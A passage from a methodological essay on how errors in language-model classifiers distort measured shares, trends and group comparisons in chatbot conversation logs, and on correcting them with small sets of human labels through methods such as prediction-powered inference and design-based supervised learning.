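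If classifiers label both the groups and the outcome, and the two sets of errors are unrelated, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by both factors. With factors of 0.62 for the groups and 0.75 for the outcome, it would be less than half the true difference.

The formula for labeled groups also assumes that, among conversations that aren't about health, the mislabeled ones are as long as the correctly labeled ones. That assumption fails if each extra message gives the classifier another chance to mistakenly detect health content. The "health" group would then include too many long conversations, and health could seem to make conversations longer even if it didn't.

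### Errors that vary with the comparison

Noisy labels are certain to weaken an association only when errors are equally common in the groups being compared. Without that condition, researchers can't safely argue, as they sometimes do, that the true association is at least as strong as the one they measured. *Writing a discussion section*, a guide for health researchers, gives the example of lung cancer patients who falsely report symptoms of depression because they want more care. If people without cancer do this less often, the data will overstate the link between depression and cancer.

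With chatbot labels, a modest change in error rates can outweigh a real difference. Suppose that personal use makes up 40% of conversations in spring and 50% in autumn. In spring, the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, for a measured share of 42%. The measured trend depends on its error rates in autumn:

| Sensitivity in autumn | False-positive rate in autumn | Measured share in autumn | Measured change (true change: +10 points) |
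|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | +8 points |
| 90% | 20% | 55% | +13 points |
| 80% | 10% | 45% | +3 points |
| 70% | 10% | 40% | −2 points |

Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, measured how far such comparisons can go wrong. They took three collections of human-labeled texts and calculated the differences between groups from the human labels and again from a model's labels. When they compared how often left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news sources mixed opinion into their sentences, Qwen3-32B's labels typically put the differences between sources off by 12 percentage points. For hate speech on different platforms, three models' labels gave typical errors of 3.3 to 5.5 points. The models had labeled every text in each collection, so none of this was sampling error. But the figures combine constant and varying errors and don't show how much each contributed.

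### Two labels from one model

When one model labels both variables, its errors can be related to each other. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* distinguishes two ways this happens. The errors may share a cause, or one variable may affect how well the other is measured.

Suppose that 20% of users are frustrated and 20% of tasks fail, with no connection between the two. In a random 10% of conversations the user writes very tersely. The classifier labels all of these as both frustrated and failed, and labels every other conversation correctly. Both measured shares are then 28%. Among conversations labeled frustrated, 49% are also labeled failed, compared with 20% of the rest. The labels have a correlation of about 0.29, although the true correlation is zero.

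One feature can also influence a model's rating of another, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, adding a famous person's endorsement to the prompt shifted a model's ratings of business models by 12 to 13 percentage points. If a classifier answers several questions about a conversation at once, a polite user or a polished reply could raise its ratings for success, complexity and satisfaction together.

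Labeling the second variable with a different model should help, but the errors may still not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that pairs of models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, shared more errors than other pairs.

Shared error could have inflated a correlation in the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index. Anthropic had one classifier estimate how many years of education a reader would need to understand the user's prompt and how many to understand Claude's response. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.87 across conversations. If the classifier overestimates how hard technical text is to read, both estimates will be too high in the same conversations.

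Anthropic's main text doesn't report a test for this, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Let *v* be the fraction of the variance in each score that comes from an error shared by both. If the classifier makes no other errors, and the shared error is unrelated to the true reading levels, the true correlation is:

true correlation = (0.87 − *v*) / (1 − *v*)

If shared error accounted for 20% of the variance, the true correlation would be 0.84, and at 50% it would be 0.74. Shared error would have to account for 87% to explain the whole observed correlation. A real link is therefore very likely, but its exact strength is uncertain.

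The classifier can also distinguish prompts from responses. Responses were about one year harder to read on average, but the gap was 2.6 years for images and graphics and close to zero for academic papers and blogs. Anthropic suggests that prompts for papers and blogs often contain a draft in the same style as the result, which is a good reason to expect a real correlation too.

Averaging over many conversations doesn't necessarily remove a shared error. Random mistakes mostly cancel in a country's average, but if the classifier overrates the difficulty of text in one language, it will raise the averages for both prompts and responses wherever people use that language. This could inflate the correlation between the two, which The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports was above 0.92 across countries in an earlier edition of Anthropic's report.

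Anthropic could test for shared error by having the classifier score each prompt without the response and each response without the prompt. It could also score either the prompts or the responses with a traditional readability formula based on word and sentence length. Using software to count one of the variables also helps avoid shared error. For example, across types of output, Claude's average autonomy had a correlation of 0.68 with the number of tokens used, which doesn't depend on a classifier's judgment. But transcript length could still affect the autonomy label if the classifier treats a long session as a sign of many decisions.

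### The rise of Expressing

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied conversations from four countries between December 2022 and February 2026. They found that Expressing, in which users share emotions, statements or reflections, rose from a few percent of conversations to about a fifth in every country. GPT-5-mini labeled the whole period, so a bridge sample would find no label drift, but the false-positive rate may still have changed over that time.

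Against one human reader's labels for 194 conversations, the classifier had a precision of 0.35 and a sensitivity of 0.78 for Expressing. Suppose those figures held at the end of the period, when the measured share was about 20%:

- Correctly labeled conversations made up 0.20 × 0.35 = 7% of the total.
- These were 78% of the true cases, so the prevalence was 0.07 / 0.78, or about 9%.
- The other 13% were false positives among the 91% of conversations that weren't Expressing, for a false-positive rate of about 14%.

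But the false-positive rate can't have been 14% throughout. A constant 14% rate would have produced a measured share of at least 14% even in months when nobody expressed anything, but the early shares were only a few percent. Either the rate was much lower in the early years, or the validation figures don't apply to the final months.

The second explanation is plausible because the researchers balanced the validation sample across countries, but not by date or by the classifier's label. The sample therefore mixes early and late conversations, and the classifier's precision on it may differ from its precision in the final months. The published scores fit best if the classifier labeled about 20 of the 194 conversations as Expressing, 7 of them correctly, and the reader found 9 true cases. That would mean 13 false positives among the 185 conversations the reader did not consider Expressing,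 or 7%.

Even a false-positive rate of 7% (13 in 185) is too high for the early period, when the Expressing share was only a few percent. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 4% to 12%. The early shares would fit only the very bottom of that range, and only if nearly all the early Expressing labels were wrong. So the false-positive rate probably did rise.

How much of the trend is real depends on how far it rose. The table assumes that the measured share went from 3% to 20% and that sensitivity was 78% throughout:

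| Assumption | True share at the start | True share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate stays at 3% | 0% | 23% |
| Precision stays at 35%, so the false-positive rate rises from 2% to 14% | 1.3% | 9% |
| All of the rise is false positives, whose rate goes from 1.5% to 19% | 2% | 2% |

The first row conflicts with the validation. With a false-positive rate of 3%, a sample in which the classifier labeled 10% of conversations as Expressing should have had a precision of about 73%. If the reader confirmed only 7 of 20, the 95% interval for precision is 15% to 59%, which is below the expected 73%. This comparison treats the reader's labels as correct, and a second reader might have accepted more of the classifier's labels.

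Roy Chowdhury and Garimella explain the low precision by noting that many conversations mix personal disclosure with a request, which suggests why false positives might have increased. One of the researchers read 100 Expressing conversations from each country, and nearly all of them asked for information, advice or help with a task. One user, for example, listed their symptoms before asking what a newly prescribed medicine does. The classifier might label this Expressing, while a person might label it Asking. If users added more background to their requests over time, the measured share of Expressing would rise. That rise would reflect a real change in how people write, even if few of them were using ChatGPT mainly to express themselves.

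The researchers' strongest evidence comes from following the same people over time. For 449 users with long histories, they compared the first three active months with the last three, a median of 20 months apart. The Expressing share rose by 13.7 percentage points (95% interval 12.0 to 15.3). It rose for 81% of users, and the average rise in each country was between 9.6 and 16.2 points. Asking fell by 10.6 points and Doing by 3.0.

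This shows that the overall rise didn't come only from new, more expressive users joining. Classifier error could still be a cause, because if the same people started to give more background, the false-positive rate would rise within each person's history too.

People who started using ChatGPT in different years also had similar Expressing shares at the same point in time, with an average gap of only 2.7 points between those who began in 2022–23 and those who began in 2024. If the rise came mainly from individual experience, the newer users should have lagged behind. The pattern fits a change that affected everyone at once, such as a more conversational chatbot. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella consider that explanation as well as the possibility that users learned they get better answers when they give background, but say their data can't separate the two. The false-positive rate could have risen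 in either case.

They call the measured Expressing share a "noisy upper bound". That is a fair warning that Expressing may be less common than measured, but it doesn't show how much of the measured increase is real. If the classifier overstated the early share by 2 points and the late share by 11, as in the second row of the table, it would overstate the increase by 9 points.

The researchers have the conversations, so they could check whether precision, the share of Expressing labels that are correct, changed over time. Reading 200 random conversations labeled Expressing from the first year and 200 from the last would measure precision in each period to within about 7 percentage points. If precision stayed the same, correctly labeled cases rose in proportion to the measured share. If it fell, part of the measured rise came from new false positives.

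### Why "you" made discussions look more toxic

Researchers rarely have enough human labels to see exactly how a classifier creates a trend. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had human labels for 1.25 million comments on news sites. Usually four crowd workers had judged each comment, and 7.6% of comments were called toxic by at least half of their raters. Yue and Vance asked whether toxicity rises as a discussion gets deeper, from the first comment to a reply, then to a reply to that reply, and so on.

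Toxicity fell slightly, by 0.12 percentage points per level, in the crowd's labels, but rose by 0.93 points per level in Claude Haiku 5.5's. Someone relying on Haiku's labels would conclude that arguments escalate, which the crowd's labels don't support.

The cause was mostly the word "you". Haiku called the comment "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Replies often address the person they answer, so forms of "you" become more common deeper in a thread. They appeared in 23% of non-toxic first comments and 61% of non-toxic comments at least six levels down.

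Yue and Vance then tested whether the word "you" itself caused the errors. They took a sample of about 60,000 comments, replaced "you" with third-person words in the 24,116 that contained it, and had Haiku label them again. This removed 67% of the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's. Changing "they" to "you" in harmless replies raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%.

Raters who saw the preceding comment also found no rise in hostility with depth, so Haiku probably wasn't noticing hostility that the crowd workers missed because they saw each comment alone. Haiku's bias also persisted among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting at all.

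Telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself made the false trend steeper, and so did letting it reason at length before answering. Showing it the preceding comment also made the problem worse. The other models that Yue and Vance tested also flagged "you" too often, but the effect on the trend was much smaller in most of the open models.

A standard correction for error rates made Haiku's result worse. Haiku found about 65% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 19% of the others, so *s* − *f* is 0.46. If these rates had been the same at every depth, Haiku would have measured a slope of 0.46 × (−0.12), or about −0.06. The remaining 0.99 points of its slope came from errors that changed with depth. The correction divides the measured slope by 0.46:

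corrected slope = 0.93 / 0.46 ≈ 2.02

Dividing by 0.46 recovers the true −0.12 from −0.06, but it also inflates the false trend from 0.99 points to 2.14. The corrected slope is more than twice the uncorrected one. More validation labels would make the estimate of 0.46 more precise but wouldn't remove the false trend, because the average rates don't show how the errors vary with depth.

For the same reason, overall agreement does not reliably reveal a distorted trend. Yue and Vance calculated that a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 could still produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level, depending on where in the threads its few errors fell. As a more direct test, they propose looking for the trend among comments that people consider non-toxic, where any rise in the classifier's flags comes from false positives. Haiku's flags on these comments rose by 1.02 points per level, compared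 with 0.01 for a single human rater.

The bias didn't appear in conversations with chatbots. Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on 78,874 turns from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue dataset, where people had labeled each turn as safe or unsafe. When they asked Haiku to flag toxic turns, it flagged safe turns with "you" no more often than safe turns without it. Also, people and chatbots address each other throughout a conversation, so "you" is about as common early on as later. This error is therefore unlikely to make ordinary chatbot conversations seem to grow more hostile as they go on.

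Haiku still got the trend in those dialogues wrong, but in the other direction. In the human labels, the share of unsafe turns rose by about 1 percentage point per turn. When Yue and Vance asked Haiku whether turns were unsafe and showed it the previous turn, the share in its labels rose only about half as fast. A safety team using Haiku's labels would underestimate how much conversations deteriorate.

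### Comparing chatbot versions

A new version of a chatbot often writes differently from the old one. It may be warmer, use more headings or add more caveats. If a classifier treats one of these features as a sign of the behavior it is meant to measure, the company may mistake a change in style for a change in that behavior.

Suppose that a company wants to know how often its chatbot flatters users. The old version does so in 10% of conversations and the new one in only 6%, but the new one also writes more warmly. The classifier finds 80% of the flattery in both versions. It wrongly flags 4% of the old version's other conversations and 12% of the new version's:

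old version: 0.80 × 10% + 0.04 × 90% = 11.6%

new version: 0.80 × 6% + 0.12 × 94% = 16.1%

Flattery fell by 4 points, but the company would report a rise of 4.5 points. It might then retrain the chatbot to sound colder, which would lower the measured share but might not reduce flattery any further.

The company can test for this bias the way Yue and Vance did. People would select replies from both versions that clearly contain no flattery, and the company would compare how often the classifier flags each version's replies. It could also change one feature of the replies at a time, for example by removing friendly openings, and count how many labels change.

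Another option is to have a separate model rewrite both versions' replies in the same plain style before labeling. This would work reasonably well for a label such as whether a reply contains a factual error, but it could remove the flattery from a reply being labeled for flattery, since praise is partly a matter of tone.

The company should also hide which version wrote a reply. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical research proposals differently depending on whether the prompt presented them as the model's own work or someone else's. The actual author made no significant difference. However, the experiment used a single model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reduce differences in style between the texts, so style could still affect scores when those differences remain.

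A new version of the chatbot can also change what users write. If it ends more replies with a question about how the user feels, more users will answer, and a classifier may label those answers as Expressing. The share of conversations with that label would then rise right after the release. Researchers could check whether users had become more expressive or were only answering more questions by comparing opening messages from before and after the release. Users write these messages before the chatbot has replied, so its questions in that conversation can't have prompted them.

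## Correcting estimates with a small set of human labels

A few hundred human labels can correct a percentage calculated from a million machine labels, if people label a random sample of the same conversations. Researchers then only need to estimate the classifier's average error, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction requires separate estimates of the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate.

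### Subtracting the average error

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the measured share and subtracts the amount by which the classifier overcounts on the human-labeled conversations. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for many kinds of estimate. For a simple share, it matches a formula that survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. Let *f* be 1 if the classifier puts a conversation in the category and 0 if it doesn't, and let *Y* be the same for the human label. With *N* machine-labeled conversations and a separate random sample of *n* that people also label:

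estimate = (average of *f* over the *N*) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n*)

Suppose that a classifier has a measured share of 20% over a very large log, and that people label 500 random conversations from that log:

| | People: member | People: not a member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: member | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Classifier: not a member | 10 | 390 | 400 |
| Total | 80 | 420 | 500 |

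False positives make up 6% of the 500 and false negatives 2%, so the classifier overcounts by 4 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 20% − 4% = 16%.

The variance of the estimate has one term for each average:

Var = Var(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N*

The difference *f* − *Y* is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 when the two labels agree. Its variance is therefore 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.04² = 0.0784. With a very large *N*, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0784/500), or 2.5 points. The 500 human labels alone would also give an estimate of 16%, but the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84/500), or 3.2 points. To reach 2.5 points without the classifier, people would have to label about 860 conversations.

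More machine labels hardly help:

| Machine-labeled conversations | Margin of error with 500 human labels |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.49 points |
| 10,000 | 2.58 points |
| 100,000 | 2.47 points |
| 1,100,000 | 2.46 points |

The last million model labels narrow the interval by only about 0.01 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 conversations that people labeled. Labeling four times as many by hand would halve the margin. A classifier that made half as many errors of each kind would instead reduce the margin to 1.7 points.

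The method requires no assumptions about how the classifier works or how accurate it is. But the classifier must be independent of the human-labeled sample, so researchers have to choose its prompt using separate development items.

### Relying less on a weak classifier

Plain PPI can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone. Suppose a category makes up 1% of conversations, and the classifier misses a fifth of those and wrongly adds another 3% of all conversations. With 500 human labels, PPI has a margin of error of about 1.55 percentage points, compared with 0.87 for the human labels alone, because the classifier's errors add more noise than its labels remove.

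Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a number λ that sets how much the estimate relies on the classifier:

estimate = human share + λ × (classifier's share over the *N* − classifier's share over the *n*)

The estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0 and is plain PPI when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased classifier. The choice of λ therefore affects only the width of the interval.

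Minimizing the variance gives the best value:

λ = Cov(*f*, *Y*) / [(1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*f*)]

For yes-or-no labels and a very large *N*, the best λ equals precision + negative predictive value − 1, the same factor by which differences shrink when a classifier's labels define the groups. In the table of 500 conversations, it is 0.70 + 0.975 − 1 = 0.675, which reduces the margin from 2.5 points to 2.2. For the rare category, it is about 0.21, and the margin is 0.80 points, slightly smaller than with human labels alone. Researchers have to estimate λ from the data. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic found, both in theory and in their experiments, that this version is essentially never worse than either alternative.

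Researchers can use the same formulas to plan a label budget. For the 16% category, and with a very large log, they would need about this many human labels:

| Target margin of error | Human labels alone | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 570 | 330 | 260 |
| 2 points | 1,290 | 750 | 590 |
| 1 point | 5,160 | 3,010 | 2,360 |
| 0.5 points | 20,650 | 12,050 | 9,450 |

Using the classifier cuts the number of human labels needed by about half, but a margin of error of half a percentage point still takes thousands. One set of labels can serve every topic in a taxonomy, since a person who reads a conversation can assign it to any of them, but a comparison of 15 countries needs a separate set for each country. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for calculating how many labels a study needs.

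### Correcting comparisons and trends

Subtracting the same average error from two groups' estimates doesn't change the gap between them, so any part of the gap that comes from labeling errors remains. Researchers comparing two groups can instead apply PPI to each group separately. For a trend, or a comparison that accounts for several variables, they can use *design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed for social science in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*.

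DSL replaces each conversation's label with a corrected value, called a *pseudo-outcome*:

pseudo-outcome = *g* + (*R*/π) × (*Y* − *g*)

Here *g* is a prediction of the human label, *R* is 1 if a person labeled the conversation and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the conversation was chosen for human labeling. The researchers proceed in three steps:

1. They train a simple model to predict human labels from the classifier's label and other known features, such as language or length. They divide the data into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others, so that a conversation's own human label never affects its prediction.
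2. They calculate the pseudo-outcome for every conversation. If nobody labeled it, this is just the prediction.
3. They run the regression they had planned, with the pseudo-outcomes in place of the labels.

Single pseudo-outcomes can look absurd. If people label one conversation in 100, and one of them has a prediction of 0.9 but a human label of 0, its pseudo-outcome is 0.9 + 100 × (0 − 0.9) = −89.1. That one conversation has to represent the errors in the 99 others that nobody read. Averaged over all the samples that could have been drawn, the value is correct:

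π × [*g* + (*Y* − *g*)/π] + (1 − π) × *g* = *Y*

This calculation shows why π must be known. If annotators skip half of the long conversations without reporting it, the real probability that a long conversation gets labeled is one in 200, but the formula still uses one in 100. The correction for long conversations is then half as large as it should be, and a trend related to length stays partly wrong.

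The probability of getting a human label must also be above zero for every conversation. If no annotator reads Urdu, *R* is always 0 for Urdu conversations. Their pseudo-outcomes are then just the classifier's predictions, and English labels, however many there are, can't show where the classifier is wrong in Urdu.

The accuracy of *g* affects only the width of the interval. In the news comments where Claude Haiku mistook "you" for a sign of toxicity, a random sample would contain more false positives deep in the threads than near the top. DSL would therefore subtract more deep in the threads, even if nobody had noticed that "you" was causing the errors.

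Estimates need correcting with human labels even when the model's labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true regression result only 40% of the time. Across 18 datasets, DSL had low bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

### Choosing what people label

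With random sampling, people spend most of their effort labeling conversations that the classifier got right. Suppose the classifier is unsure about a fifth of the log and mislabels 30% of those conversations, but only 2.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is then 8%, as in the table of 500. If people label 250 conversations from each group, and the researchers weight the groups by their true sizes, PPI's margin falls from 2.5 points to about 2.0. A purely random sample would need roughly 45% more labels for the same precision.

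In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into *confidence-driven inference*. The language model outputs its confidence in each label, and people are more likely to check the items where an error seems likely. The final estimate accounts for the items' unequal chances of being checked. In studies of politeness, stance and bias in text, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%.

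Every item should have some chance of being selected for human labeling, because a model is often confident when it makes systematic errors. If people labeled only the 500 items the model was least confident about, every other item would have zero probability of selection. One implementation of confidence-driven inference therefore mixes in 10% uniform sampling.

Apart from uncertainty, another reason to favor a conversation for human labeling is that it influences a trend much more than others do. Yue and Vance studied how toxicity changes with thread length, a statistic that depends heavily on the few comments in short threads, which a small uniform sample rarely includes. In simulated audits with small samples, the 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 55% of the time with PPI++ and 79% with DSL, depending on the classifier, dataset and statistic.

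The paper's method, Threadsafe, favors comments for human labeling that affect the trend most and are hardest to predict. Its confidence intervals had their nominal coverage with 250 or more human labels. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, they were about three-quarters as wide as DSL's. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out the rise in toxicity found with Haiku's labels.

### Keeping the classifier's probabilities

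A classifier that must choose one label doesn't distinguish a clear case from a close call. "Rewrite this HR complaint" might be 98% likely to concern work and "make this email more formal" only 55%, but both are labeled "work". To test whether keeping the probabilities helps, Wang and Li asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for a probability for every category, then compared these with the most likely label alone.

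The probabilities gave smaller errors in only five of nine combinations of model and dataset when used without human labels, but in all nine when combined with 300 to 500 human labels. In combination, they reduced the typical error in the estimated differences between groups by 3% to 21% with a PPI-style correction and by 0.6% to 4% with DSL. The reduction may be smaller with DSL because its prediction step already recovers some of the same information. Keeping the probabilities was worth about 6% to 12% of the human labels for two of the datasets, and between nothing and 6% for the third, on hate speech.

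Even inaccurate probabilities help if people are more likely to give a label to texts with a higher probability for that label. This was true of news sentences that the models called factual or opinionated, but not of those they called mixed. Storing the probabilities costs little, so a company that might later correct its figures has good reason to keep them.

The same results show that correction can increase error when a model's labels have little bias. On a dataset of protest reports, Qwen's uncorrected labels were typically off by 3.4 points, while the DSL estimates based on 450 human labels were off by 4.3 to 4.4 because the correction added noise. Without human labels, researchers couldn't have known that the bias was small. On the news sentences, DSL reduced Qwen's error from 12.3 points to between 11.3 and 11.5.

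### How often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how much this matters for research findings. They repeated 37 labeling tasks, such as recognizing hate speech or a text's political leaning, from 21 published social science studies. They used 18 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and GPT-4o families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters where the size is public, and 199 prompts, five to seven per task. This produced 13 million labels.

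They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about a difference between two groups of texts. One was whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and one with each set of machine labels, and checked whether both reached the same verdict at the 5% significance level:

| Labels from | False difference found | Real difference missed | Real difference reversed | Overall risk |
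|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first percentage column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two cover those where they did. The overall risk weights the two kinds of hypothesis equally, so the 31% isn't an estimate of how many published findings are wrong. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

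Accuracy on single texts poorly predicted whether the conclusion would be right. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common on tasks where people agreed closely. In a statistical model of wrong conclusions, giving the classifier examples or more detailed instructions explained very little. The risk was highest near the significance threshold, where it approached 70%.

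Part of this risk comes from the significance threshold. If the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.04 and the machine labels give 0.06, Baumann and colleagues count a missed difference, though the two results are nearly the same. They also tested whether the two estimates differed significantly from each other, and found that they did in 58% to 66% of the cases with a wrong conclusion, so many of the errors were substantial, but not all. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. However, the researchers removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which probably made the tasks easier than real ones.

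Researchers' freedom to choose a model and prompt is a separate risk. For 94% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, and for 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Baumann and colleagues call any wrong conclusion caused by these choices *LLM hacking*, whether deliberate or not. They recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts in advance and report every combination they tried.

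### What corrections gain and lose

Baumann and colleagues also compared 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels. Simply replacing some machine labels with human ones didn't help much, and false differences still appeared in 30% to 38% of cases. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, the rate was about 10%. Confidence-driven inference reduced the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered it substantially.

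In return, the corrected methods missed many more real differences because their intervals are wider. Their miss rate was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of mixing the labels without a correction. Suppose a share rises by 3 points between spring and autumn, and the classifier has the error rates in the table of 500 conversations. With 500 human labels from each season, PPI would detect the rise only about 40% of the time, and human labels alone about 25% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, PPI would need about 1,370 human labels per season. An uncorrected comparison of two million machine labels would almost always find a significant change, but it would also find one if only the classifier's errors had changed.

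On average, 1,000 human labels alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. This seems to conflict with PPI++ and confidence-driven inference, which should do at least as well as human labels alone. It also seems to conflict with the results of Wang and Li, whose DSL estimates beat human labels alone in all nine comparisons when they kept the probabilities.

Several differences between the studies could explain this. Wang and Li used newer models and measured the size of errors, whereas Baumann and colleagues counted wrong verdicts. The guarantees also apply to large samples, and a correction estimated from 100 labels can be unstable. The datasets behind *Large Language Model Hacking* had at most about 10,000 texts each, and 1,000 human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset. Machine labels add less when people have already read most of the texts, so a good classifier should add more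 in a log of a million conversations, where 1,000 labels cover 0.1%. The finding is therefore a stronger argument for collecting human labels than for discarding the machine labels.

### Random labels from private logs

All these corrections require people to read a random sample of the conversations that the percentage covers. The privacy rule for *How People Use ChatGPT* prohibited this.

If a company allowed an outside audit of 500 random conversations, the four counts from it would be enough to correct one share with PPI. Correcting a trend would require a separate set of counts for each period. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to spread the human-labeled texts over any periods or sources they intend to compare.

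Asking users for permission solves the privacy problem but can break the sampling rule. Suppose 5% of users let people read their conversations, and the classifier overcounts a topic by 4 points among them and by 8 points among everyone else. The overall error is 7.8 points, but the correction would remove only 4. A large sample from the 5% would give a narrow interval around an estimate that is still 3.8 points too high.

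Deleted conversations cause a similar problem. If a user deletes a conversation after the classifier has labeled it, nobody can read it, so its probability of human labeling drops to zero. Companies can reduce this problem by choosing the conversations for human labeling on the day they run the classifier.

Some companies might let people read summaries instead of transcripts. The correction would then estimate the share that people would find in the summaries, and couldn't restore anything the summaries leave out.

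A small random sample is not enough to correct estimates of rare behavior. Suppose a behavior occurs in 0.1% of conversations, but the classifier flags 0.2% because another 0.1% are false positives. In 61% of random samples of 500, people would find no errors (0.999⁵⁰⁰). The correction would then be zero, and with 1.1 million machine labels the formula would give an interval of 0.19% to 0.21%, which excludes the true share of 0.1%. People would have to read far more of the flagged conversations, plus a known fraction of the rest.

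When companies can meet these conditions, a corrected estimate reflects the share human annotators would have found, whichever classifier produced the machine labels. If a company collects new human labels for every report and annotators keep applying the same definitions, changing the classifier affects the width of the interval but doesn't shift the series.

### When the human labels are wrong

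The corrections treat human labels as the truth. If the annotators are wrong, the corrected figure will be too. Suppose that 20% of messages truly concern work, but annotators recognize only 16% because some requests give no sign of the user's job. If a classifier correctly estimated the share at 20%, PPI would change the estimate to 16%. The interval wouldn't include the true share, and more labels from the same annotators would only make it narrower.

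Even random errors by annotators bias the result. If they mislabel 5% of all messages at random, a true share of 16% becomes an estimated share of 0.95 × 16% + 0.05 × 84% = 19.4%. The relative effect is much larger for rare categories, because nearly all the errors are false positives.

Ambiguous messages are easier to handle because, instead of 0 or 1, *Y* can be the fraction of annotators who chose the label. The corrected share then estimates the average of this fraction over the whole log.

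### What a stand-in corpus can supply

Researchers can do much of the preparation on public conversations. They can use them to choose a prompt, train annotators and find sentences in the definitions that people interpret differently. They can also estimate how often the classifier and people disagree, which indicates roughly how many labels they will need. For DSL, they can train the prediction *g* on public data, since a poor prediction widens the interval without biasing the estimate.

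A stand-in corpus can supply the correction itself only if the classifier's average error is the same there as in the private logs. The transfer problem is stricter here because the average error also depends on how common the category is. The classifier in the table of 500 has a sensitivity of 87.5% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%. In the private logs, where the true share is 16%, it overcounts by 4 points. In a public corpus with the same error rates but a true share of 40%, it would undercount by 0.7 points. Subtracting that error from the measured share of 20% would give 20.7%, plus or minus 2.7 points with 500 public labels. The corrected figure would be further from the true 16% than the original, and its interval would exclude the true share.

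If only public labels are available, the Rogan–Gladen correction is the better choice because it requires sensitivity and the false-positive rate to be the same in the public and target data, but allows prevalence to differ. In this example, it would recover 16% exactly. Angelopoulos and colleagues also extend PPI to certain kinds of difference between the labeled data and the target population, but analysts must still know how the two differ, and they can't learn that from public labels alone.
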